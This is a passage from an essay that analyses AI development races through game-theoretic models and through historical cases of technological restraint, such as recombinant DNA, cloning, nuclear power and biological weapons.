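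The situation could also be better than a stag hunt. Carlsmith points out that a second rushing country might add danger. Suppose both countries finish their AI, each could fail independently, and either failure is fatal. The chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Against a rushing rival, rushing is then worth only 0.14 and holding back is worth 0.16, so a country should hold back whatever its rival does.

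*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a true prisoner's dilemma. A country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's:

U = mᵢ − ψmⱼ

Here ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, and both countries cut safety work to the minimum they can. This follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for disaster. The paper justifies the omission by calling defeat by a rival an immediate danger and loss of control a prospective one. That may be a fair description of how security officials think, but it is a poor reason for them to keep thinking that way, particularly as the prospective danger gets closer.

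Winning may also be worth less than racers suppose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first country to build general AI would gain a decisive advantage over all others. A rival might steal the finished model, for instance, or close much of the gap through less ambitious spying. If AI began improving itself fast enough to secure the lead, the same speed would make losing control more likely. They don't consider these points conclusive, and they lower the expected benefit of racing only modestly. In their payoff table, even this modest reduction means that racing is no longer the best response to every move a rival might make.

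*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses three simple games to show how the best choice in a race depends on the danger. In the arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player with more weapons than the other takes all ten units the other owns. Building is always better. The suicide race has the same costs, but if anyone builds, everyone loses everything, so a player has no reason to build even if a rival plans to. In the safety-or-suicide race, there is a 50% chance of ruin if anyone builds, and otherwise the arms race rules apply. Building alone then has an expected payoff of −1, against 0 if neither builds. If the other player builds, the expected payoff is −6 for building and −10 for abstaining, so each player should do what the other does.

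With Grace's payoffs, the arms race becomes a stag hunt when the chance of ruin passes 45%, and nobody should build at all once it passes 90%. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, since human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of a research programme. But the suicide race, in which nobody should build, shows that restraint sometimes needs no treaty. Grace observes that people all over the world avoid eating sand simply because they know it is a bad idea.

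### The number of racers and what they know

AI has more than two developers, and they choose how careful to be as well as whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this. Each of *n* teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and another team's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams value a rival's success as much as their own when *e* is 0, and no more than a disaster when *e* is 1.

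Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, even its own. If a team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Gain and loss balance when

s = µ / (en)

and teams take full precautions if µ is at least *en*. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams are perfectly safe, while five teams face a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity brings the five teams' risk down to 20%.

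Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. For the two teams just described, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows any team's skill, including its own, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both know everyone's. A leader who can see a competitor close behind cuts safety to stay in front. However, when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own. And if teams know only their own skill, and skill matters a great deal, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

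This model is a poor argument for secrecy about AI in 2026, because its teams choose their safety level once and can't react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment, from a full pause (0) to racing at full speed (1). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

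The result depends on λ, a measure of how likely disaster is when both firms race:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown.
- If λ is between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still stable and unconditional racing isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between them, at 0.9. When a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will never slow down, it gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races at once and 0.3396 if it slows down. The loss from slowing down is under 2%, but it is enough to keep the race going, even though both firms would prefer to slow down together.

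In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can enforce a slowdown themselves because each threatens to race if the other does. This works only if each firm can see what its rival is doing. A firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds if its capabilities stay hidden until deployment, and in the middle range of risk, a long enough delay in responding makes a slowdown impossible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing itself encourages secrecy, so a race can destroy the conditions for ending it. If safety research has fallen too far behind, the leading firm in the model no longer finds it worth waiting and races forever.

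Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about their own profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted any of the harm to everyone else. Their results are pessimistic in that respect, but optimistic in assuming just two firms, which agree about the danger.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and each state's choice depends mainly on how bad it thinks that catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. When two states are level and the winner takes everything, a joint pause is stable if they think the catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only if the ratio is at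 least about 8.9. Between those figures the states are in a stag hunt, where each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If the states are less sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the figures can fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves the odds of winning by less.

In an unequal race, a leader who expects to win anyway may be happy to pause, while a laggard may see the pause as its only chance to overtake. This complicates the common hope that a responsible leader could use its lead to slow down.

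Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the order on AI safety that President Biden signed in 2023. This evidence is thin, because President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and polls measure voters' fears rather than what a government would give up to avoid losing control. (Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) The model is more useful for showing what would have to change. Its formulas show a large effect from persuading two governments that catastrophe would be three times as bad as victory would be good, even if neither comes to like or trust the other more.

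### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

In early 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. *The AI Race*, an essay critical of race thinking, quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Engineers make much the same argument about their jobs, and governments about their national programmes. The argument holds only if someone else is certain to do the work, about as quickly and no more carefully. People who make it usually also conclude that nobody can blame a person who was replaceable.

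If one developer stops, the chance that another will build the same thing depends on how many others there are. If five others each had an even chance of stopping, independently of one another, the chance that at least one carried on would be 97%. The argument that someone else will build it is often strong for a single company thinking about its next model. But the 97% figure assumes that developers decide independently, and they don't. They buy chips from the same few suppliers and answer to a handful of governments, and a frightening accident would alarm all of them at once. The more their decisions depend on such common causes, the further the chance that at least one carries on falls below 97%.

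Whether an individual can be replaced depends on the person. In *Technocalvinism*, his reply to Mechanize, Drago argues that few people can really advance the most capable AI, and that companies know it. He cites a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta, which then reportedly added $500 million. A company wouldn't offer that much to someone it could easily replace. Most engineers are much easier to replace.

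Even if someone else is certain to build a technology eventually, they may take years to do it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, as Grace recounts. Demand was high, since bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Far more money and people are pursuing AI today than pursued penicillin, so an 11-year gap is unlikely. Still, penicillin shows that a large reward doesn't always lead someone to develop a technology promptly.

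How soon a competitor could build the same technology can also depend on what the developer itself does. Drago traces the present investment boom to OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT, a product that most people at the company did not expect to succeed. Google had earlier published the design that such models depend on, which he thinks was not the most profitable choice. A developer who says that others are close behind may be right, but it may have helped them catch up by publishing a result or proving that a market exists.

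Someone who believes that the replacement developer would be reckless has a better argument for building than someone who expects it to be about as careful as they are, and several frontier developers have justified their existence this way. In Carlsmith's example, each country expects its rival to be ten points more dangerous, but they can't both be right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. If each decides alone, the most optimistic of them sets the pace, and that person is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

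A careful developer also has options besides building first. In Grace's spreadsheet model, two players divide their effort between capability and safety, and safety work by one partly protects the other. In one example, the rival puts everything into capability. AI that doesn't share its makers' aims has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of permanently locking in a mediocre outcome. The rival is also somewhat more likely than the other player to waste or misuse a success. The other player would have an even chance of winning if it invested nothing in safety, and no chance if it invested everything. Its best choice in the model is still to put everything into safety, though most people would say it should race. Half of that work carries over to the rival, and a fairly safe victory by the rival is better than an unsafe victory of its own.

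Grace thinks the models are probably not very good, and the result would change if the rival ignored other people's safety research. The models still show that racing isn't obviously the best choice, even against an opponent who will certainly race, and that the best choice depends heavily on numbers nobody knows.

Even if the same AI would arrive on the same day whoever built it, Drago denies that this excuses the builder, and compares "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders". The usual defence, that an action which makes no difference does no harm, would also excuse a contract killer whose client would otherwise have hired someone else. And if ten companies together cause a disaster, and each can truthfully say that the other nine would have caused it anyway, the defence clears all ten and leaves nobody responsible.

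Carlsmith gives several reasons why a developer might drop out of the race even if others will continue. It may find it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity. It may hope to reduce the pressure on the others slightly, or want to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. It can also still do safety research that all of them can use. None of these reasons guarantees a better outcome, and someone who cares only about outcomes could justify staying in the race if that made the result safer. But they would need evidence that it did, and the fact that someone else would have taken their place isn't evidence of that.

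### Drago's reply to Mechanize

Drago accepts that competition is powerful but argues that people can change what wins. The method is differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that make things safer or better so that they arrive before or instead of more harmful ones. His main example is renewable energy. Wind and solar power could not compete with coal at first, but governments subsidised them and investors backed them through years of losses. Manufacturers learned to make turbines and panels more cheaply as they produced more of them, and in many places wind and solar power now cost less than coal.

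Drago hopes for something similar with AI that helps people work rather than replaces them. Far more individuals would buy such tools than there are companies trying to automate their staff, so the makers would get feedback and improve faster. People threatened by automation would have good reason to pay for something that kept them employable. But they need wages to pay for it, and the market will disappear if enough of them lose their jobs first, so he thinks the effort has to start now.

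This is a better answer to adaptationism than an appeal to conscience, because it doesn't ask anyone to accept permanent defeat. It also depends on a good deal going right. Solar panels and coal plants both make electricity, and a buyer can hardly tell the difference. An assistant that needs a worker and a machine that doesn't are not such close substitutes, as Mechanize's cleaning robots illustrate. Renewables also had decades to catch up. Drago says plainly that he can't guarantee success. (He is a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI of the kind he recommends, so both sides of this dispute have something to sell.)

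Drago also calls Mechanize inconsistent. He argues that a company that believed full automation was inevitable would have no need to recruit people to bring it about, just as Karl Marx had no need to call for a revolution that history had already guaranteed. This is not quite right, because Mechanize accepts that people can speed up automation, and a firm may want to be early to something inevitable because the early firms make the money. Drago is more convincing when he says that talk of inevitability helps with recruitment. An engineer who has doubts about a job will accept it more easily if told that refusing would change nothing.

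### Races that only one side was running

Everything so far assumes that the competitors know they are in a race. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes two occasions when American experts raced against an opponent who had not started racing.

The physicist Leo Szilard and others pressed the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments minister and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the labour and materials elsewhere. The American project went ahead and took 0.4% of the country's output in 1944, although there turned out to be no German bomb to deter. The Soviet Union stole secrets from the project, which let its scientists build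 their own bomb sooner than they otherwise could have.

In the late 1950s, RAND Corporation analyst Daniel Ellsberg and many of his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Army and Navy doubted it, but to little effect, and the United States rushed to build missiles. A secret estimate in 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles at a single site, compared with about forty for the United States. Ellsberg and Szilard both came to bitterly regret their roles in the nuclear arms race.

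The two mistakes were of different kinds. The atomic scientists were right to press for a bomb on the evidence they had in 1942, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts, because a Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified the effort. Their mistake was to continue after it became clear, by the end of 1944, that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. In the missile case, better information existed at the time, but officials kept it secret. Governments can also underestimate a rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to test its first atomic bomb much later than 1949, when it did.

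AI developers are competing, and they release rival products every few months. It is harder to know whether a foreign government is racing to build superintelligence or mainly wants useful AI in its factories. Opponents of a pause point to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced plans for superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment, as Roussel and colleagues report. Such an announcement is some evidence of a race, but it is also addressed to investors. Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake, and that faking them could lead other countries to pursue abilities nobody has.

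### Whether believing in a race can start one

In a stag hunt, a country's mistaken belief about its rival can come true because the country acts on it. With the first set of payoffs in the table, a country should go slowly only if it thinks there is at least a 57% chance that its rival will. If it puts the chance at 50%, it rushes. The rival sees this, lowers its own estimate and rushes too. If both had started at 65%, both would have gone slowly.

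How much trust is needed depends on what the countries stand to lose. If the home country valued an order led by its rival at 0.8 instead of 0.4, and a shared one at 0.9, it would need only a 23% chance that the rival would hold back. Reducing enmity therefore makes trust more likely and also reduces how much is needed.

Grace objects that Americans too readily assume that only the United States has a decision to make. If fear of China is all that keeps Washington from restraining AI, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down. And if the danger is real, it threatens China as much as the United States. Yet people tend to think it realistic to expect a rival to believe whatever would make it race hardest.

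Someone who thinks the race is unavoidable can answer that the incentives exist whatever anyone believes about them. In the second column of the table, trust doesn't help, because a country certain that its rival will go slowly still does better to rush. Only changing the payoffs can help. Even in the stag hunt, a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0.16, half of what it would have got by racing, and a leader who has made that mistake once is unlikely to hold back again.

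One sceptical government is also enough to cause a race. Suppose one government accepts the 50% and 60% risks and the other puts them at 20% and 30%. The second will rush whatever the first does. The first knows this, so its best reply is to rush as well, even though it believes the danger is grave. Carlsmith allows for players who would not want a joint slowdown even if offered one. With these values, a government that sees no risk of extinction expects 0.7 from either racing or a shared slowdown, so the slightest disadvantage to delay would make it refuse. Such a government would have to change its mind about the danger before it agreed to slow down, and reassuring it about its rival's intentions would not help.

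## Technologies that were held back

A payoff table can show when a country would benefit from holding back, but not whether countries ever do. Barnett and colleagues expect refusal to fail whenever a technology offers quick, overwhelming advantages. Grace thinks that people often refuse or delay valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics, and that the opposing economic forces are weaker than most people suppose. They disagree partly because "restraint" can mean at least four things.

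### Four kinds of restraint

People may never develop a technology. The physicist Edward Teller had plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. They may develop a technology later than they could have, as biologists did when they postponed certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974. They may develop it without deploying it. In the 1960s, the United States set off nuclear explosions to test whether they could be used to dig harbours and canals, but it never dug one that way. Or they may deploy it under tight limits, as countries with nuclear power stations do.

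Only the first kind of restraint would determine whether superintelligence arrives. The second affects when it arrives, and the third, limits on deployment, affects what form it takes. A frontier developer that trains a model and keeps it in the laboratory is limiting deployment, which prevents the public from misusing the model but doesn't help much if somebody steals it. An example of one kind of restraint is therefore weak evidence that another is possible. Strict rules for reactors, for instance, don't show that anyone could have prevented the invention of the reactor.

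### Three lists of cases

Grace's list includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning, recreational drugs and several kinds of weapon, as well as a good deal of medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace describes the list as guesses, partly inspired by a spreadsheet by Maas and by the language model GPT-3.

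*Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of the spreadsheet's cases. The full list has about 160 candidates, and Maas says many still need much more analysis. Quite a few are not really refusals. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle because nobody thought of it. The English did without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas also suggests that early electric cars lost out because buyers found petrol cars more masculine, though poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. He acknowledges that worries about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure appear to have been decisive in only a few cases.

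AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, and then pick promising ones to study. By October 2023, the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed 14 plausible cases, of which the group had investigated three: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

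Two of those three cases are doubtful. Cooling the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. But it is unclear who could collect those benefits, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that nobody would be expected to deploy the technique while the damage from warming is still fairly low. Opponents have clearly stopped research on it, though. Trials that deliberately infect participants might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more. Researchers also ran at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018, so regulators had limited them without banning them.

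Of the three examples, nuclear power is the strongest case of a technology being held back, though only in some countries. The evidence is weaker for the two popular examples from earlier history. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds little evidence that the Ottoman Empire had a comprehensive ban on printing, and considers both the content and the effect of China's bans on overseas trade highly debatable.

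### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and urged Berg to stop the experiment. Mertz dropped it (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

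By 1974 other researchers had used related methods to copy animal genes in bacteria. That July, Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One gave bacteria forms of drug resistance that their species did not already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this moratorium as "universally observed". In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, that the work should go on under strict guidelines.

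After the scientists had restrained themselves, their main American funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), issued rules in 1976 for every institution that received its money. Private companies followed the rules voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025).

The moratorium delayed most laboratories by about seven months, though some experiments had to wait longer. A few people lost more, including Mertz, who had given up an experiment that might have made her reputation. Stanford, meanwhile, applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The two inventors named in the application, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed Berg's letter. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976.

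The best-known breach came soon afterwards, during the race to clone the insulin gene. Early in 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the mistake on 4 February and kept working with the results for about another month before somebody destroyed them. The university investigated only after rumours had spread. Yi also reports a later suspicion that the team had not done its published experiment as described. No inspector was ever involved. The rules worked mostly because biologists worked openly and depended on public grants, but within a year a commercial race was already straining the rules.

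The NIH relaxed many of the rules as it became clear that people had greatly overstated the danger. The organisers had only ever asked for a delay, and they got it. They also had a selfish reason to act. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg recalling that researchers feared a public debate would lead to crippling restrictions on their field.

### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that for the next five years Wired magazine regularly told its readers that human cloning was the future and that they should get used to it. Most countries banned human cloning instead, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists.

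National legislatures restrained cloning by scientists and clinics in their own countries. Grace finds it notable that governments did this without any explicit agreement, although cloning might have made their countries more competitive. Barnett and colleagues concede that cloning looks like a real counterexample to their view, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to bring much advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Sandberg offers a simpler explanation, that very few people want cloning.

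The ban on human cloning has lasted nearly 30 years, but it is a poor test of whether people can resist a tempting technology, because keeping it has probably meant giving up very little. A government that cloned its best soldiers, for example, would have to raise the clones and wait about 20 years for the first recruits.

More people might want heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants inherit, because it could spare families a genetic disease. After the editing tool CRISPR made this practical, a group that included some of the organisers of Asilomar called for a voluntary ban. Despite this, a researcher in China, He Jiankui, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Some scientists abroad had known of his plans. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

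The authorities therefore punished the breach but did not prevent it. Other researchers did not rush to follow He. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* later counted him as the only researcher to have modified human beings in this way. This one violation did limited damage because it produced a few children rather than something others could copy and run.

### Nuclear power

In 1973 the American government expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. Nuclear power's share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and a national movement grew out of such campaigns. The movement never won a national ban, but regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those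 begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) found that the United States had built only two reactors begun since 1978, both in Georgia.

Restraint explains at most part of nuclear power's high cost. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse* also blames rising wages, more expensive materials and the American practice of designing each reactor separately. AI Impacts itself is unsure whether campaigners deliberately used regulation to stop nuclear power or regulators had no reason to care whether anyone built a plant.

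Voters and governments elsewhere made more explicit choices. In a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, 70–80% of Italian voters took the anti-nuclear side, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but 94% of voters rejected it in 2011, a few months after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Germany decided that same year to phase out its reactors and closed the last one in April 2023. By contrast, France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power.

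To estimate what the United States gave up, AI Impacts supposed that a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, came from cheaper nuclear plants instead of coal. The switch would save $20 per megawatt-hour, or $16 billion a year. It would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year, because coal causes about 25 deaths for every million megawatt-hours, mostly through air pollution. If the plants replaced natural gas instead, they would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. In Germany, closing half the reactors raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused about 1,100 deaths a year.

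Breaches were easy to detect because nobody can build a nuclear power station in secret. This restraint, one of the best examples of its kind, has lasted in Italy, but demand for AI is helping to weaken it in the United States, where President Trump ordered a reform of the nuclear regulator in May 2025. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticizes the change and warns that loosening the rules to power generative AI could lead officials to tolerate more exposure to radiation.

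### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* links his decision to pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. The programme had already produced working weapons. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that the military had accepted seven agents for use and that plants such as the one at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could produce 650 tons a month. The United States could do without these weapons because it also had nuclear missiles.

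The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries signed in April 1972 and which came into force in March 1975, forbids the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed, but according to Davis, its leaders did not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to disarm, and they regarded the treaty as worthless. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a massive expansion of the program beginning at that time.

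In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian biotechnology and drugs business. It had 52 sites, and civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of them. Biopreparat probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with another 15,000 at military laboratories, and cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years. That was cheap compared with nuclear weapons. Before 1985 the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles with plague warheads available.

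The outside world had one good chance to notice the Soviet programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. American officials accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but documents at the National Security Archive show that some scientists pointed out the anthrax could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allows. Proof came only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989. British and American experts first visited the sites in January 1991. A second defector, Ken Alibek, arrived in 1992 (CISSM, 2013), and the two governments were still challenging Russia about the programme in 1993.

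The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of employees, but it took about 15 years and a defector to expose it. Iraq also built a secret programme after the Biological Weapons Convention, and made about 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin, measured before it was concentrated. Russia says it now has no biological weapons, but Western officials still have doubts, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*.

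Imperiale and Casadevall view the convention more favorably. It has 188 parties, and they know of no documented case in the past 50 years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. That record is encouraging, though fear of retaliation and of infecting one's own side may explain much of it. It offers no reassurance that states have stopped developing such weapons. The Soviet case also shows that one country's sincere restraint may not reassure a rival that cannot verify it.

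### How AI compares

The table rates the four cases and AI on five features that affect how hard restraint is. The ratings are rough judgements, and those for recombinant DNA describe the situation in 1974.

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Ease of concealment | Capable actors | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Promising, unproven | Uncertain | High | Many laboratories | None |
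| Cloning and heritable editing | Low so far | Low, and slow to arrive | High until a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | One scandal |
| Nuclear power | High, with substitutes | Indirect, through weapons | Very low | Dozens of states | Chernobyl, Fukushima |
| Biological weapons | None | High, with substitutes | High | Many states | Sverdlovsk, which officials hid |
| The most capable AI | Very high | High | Low for training sites, high for finished models | A few companies in two main countries | Incidents, but no Chernobyl |

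Of these technologies, AI is the hardest to hold back in terms of its value, but one of the easier ones in terms of how many actors are capable of building it. *Muddling Along* points out that at several stages of the supply chain for advanced chips, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work. A government that wanted to stop the largest training runs could start with those companies. Concealment is harder to judge. Large data centres are easy to find, but from outside, one training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. A finished model is also software, so people can copy it, which they can't do with a reactor.

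Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when the equipment is large, costly and visible, when few people want the technology, and when there is a single point of decision. AI depends on such equipment for now, but many people clearly want it, and it would have a single point of decision only if governments created one. He also finds that bans affect research more than the technologies themselves, because researchers usually work in the open and want funding and prestige. This is a reason to act before the research is finished.

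Accidents were a major reason for restraint on nuclear power, although the public response bore little relation to the number of deaths. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima. AI has had no accident that the public remembers in this way. AI developers also have something to sell every few months, whereas the technologies that states abandoned, according to Maas, often took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell in the meantime.

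The cases also differ in how much failure people could tolerate. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a policy that prevents half of them does half the good. If a single superintelligence could cause a global disaster, a ban as leaky as any of these four would not be enough. (Sandberg notes that none of the bans he studied was watertight.)

### Technologies with both commercial and military value

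None of the four technologies had great commercial and military value and also lacked a good substitute, which is the main reason to doubt that they are a guide to AI. Barnett and colleagues set nuclear power aside because it has substitutes, and argue that nuclear weapons are the proper test. They add three examples of failed control. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but its efforts to restrict it collapsed within five years.

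Even nuclear weapons were only partly held back. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and most ended without a bomb. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have them, and nobody has tested a larger one than the Soviet Union did in 1961. This is good evidence that states can limit how far and how fast a decisive technology spreads. But the first country able to build the bomb did so, and used it within weeks of the first test, so the record doesn't show that states can prevent such a technology from arriving, and for AI the first success may be the one that matters.

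Drago objects that the claim about decisive advantages is unfalsifiable. If people develop a technology, Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize can say it was decisive, and if people don't, they can say it wasn't. The objection is fair when people judge the advantage afterwards. Maas warns that historians make a similar mistake when they assume that a state that abandoned a weapon must have known it would never work. But Barnett and colleagues could answer the objection by naming decisive technologies in advance, and they have named one, AI that replaces workers.

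Another reply, from *Muddling Along*, is that politicians don't know that AI will make their countries rich. They have only been told so, and promoters of many other technologies have told them the same. This argument was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now, when AI writes much of the code at the companies that build it.

The objection still holds after these replies, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Barnett and colleagues draw. Steam engines, aeroplanes and computers had great commercial and military value, and no major power refused them for long. But hardly anyone thought they might destroy the countries that adopted them. No past technology has been both that valuable and that dangerous to its owner, so history contains no direct test of what governments would do if they believed a technology was both.

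### Forgotten technologies and unfinished delays

Lists of technologies that were held back are incomplete, as are lists of simultaneous inventions. A weapon that officials considered and dropped may be recorded only in an archived memo, while people remember the arms-control treaties that failed. Maas concludes that people probably underestimate how common restraint has been.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. Grace, Maas and AI Impacts were looking for examples of restraint and found some. None of them started with a complete list of tempting technologies and counted how many of those technologies people refused, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 160 candidates. To estimate one, a researcher would have to choose technologies without knowing what became of them, for example by taking every weapon that a defence ministry seriously considered in a given decade.

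Many of the apparent successes could also still fail. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody breaks a worldwide ban for good. The ban then has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, about as long as the one on human cloning has lasted, but only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Even with a 3% yearly chance, it would have about a 40% chance of lasting 30 years. Three decades without a cloned child therefore fit quite well with the view of Barnett and colleagues that a ban only delays a technology.

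Restraint can also end suddenly. Climate scientists avoided publishing on geoengineering for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. AI Impacts finds that most worldwide pauses in the historical record lasted about 50 years, so they provide little evidence about whether a permanent ban would hold. A 50-year delay would still be far longer than any the leading AI companies have asked for.

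## Choosing the timing and the form

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that bans only delay a technology and that transformative AI will eventually come, people could still influence when it comes, which protective technologies are ready by then, and whether developers design it to assist workers or replace them. These choices matter more the longer their effects last, and some effects last far longer than anyone intended.

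### Path dependence and the order of arrival

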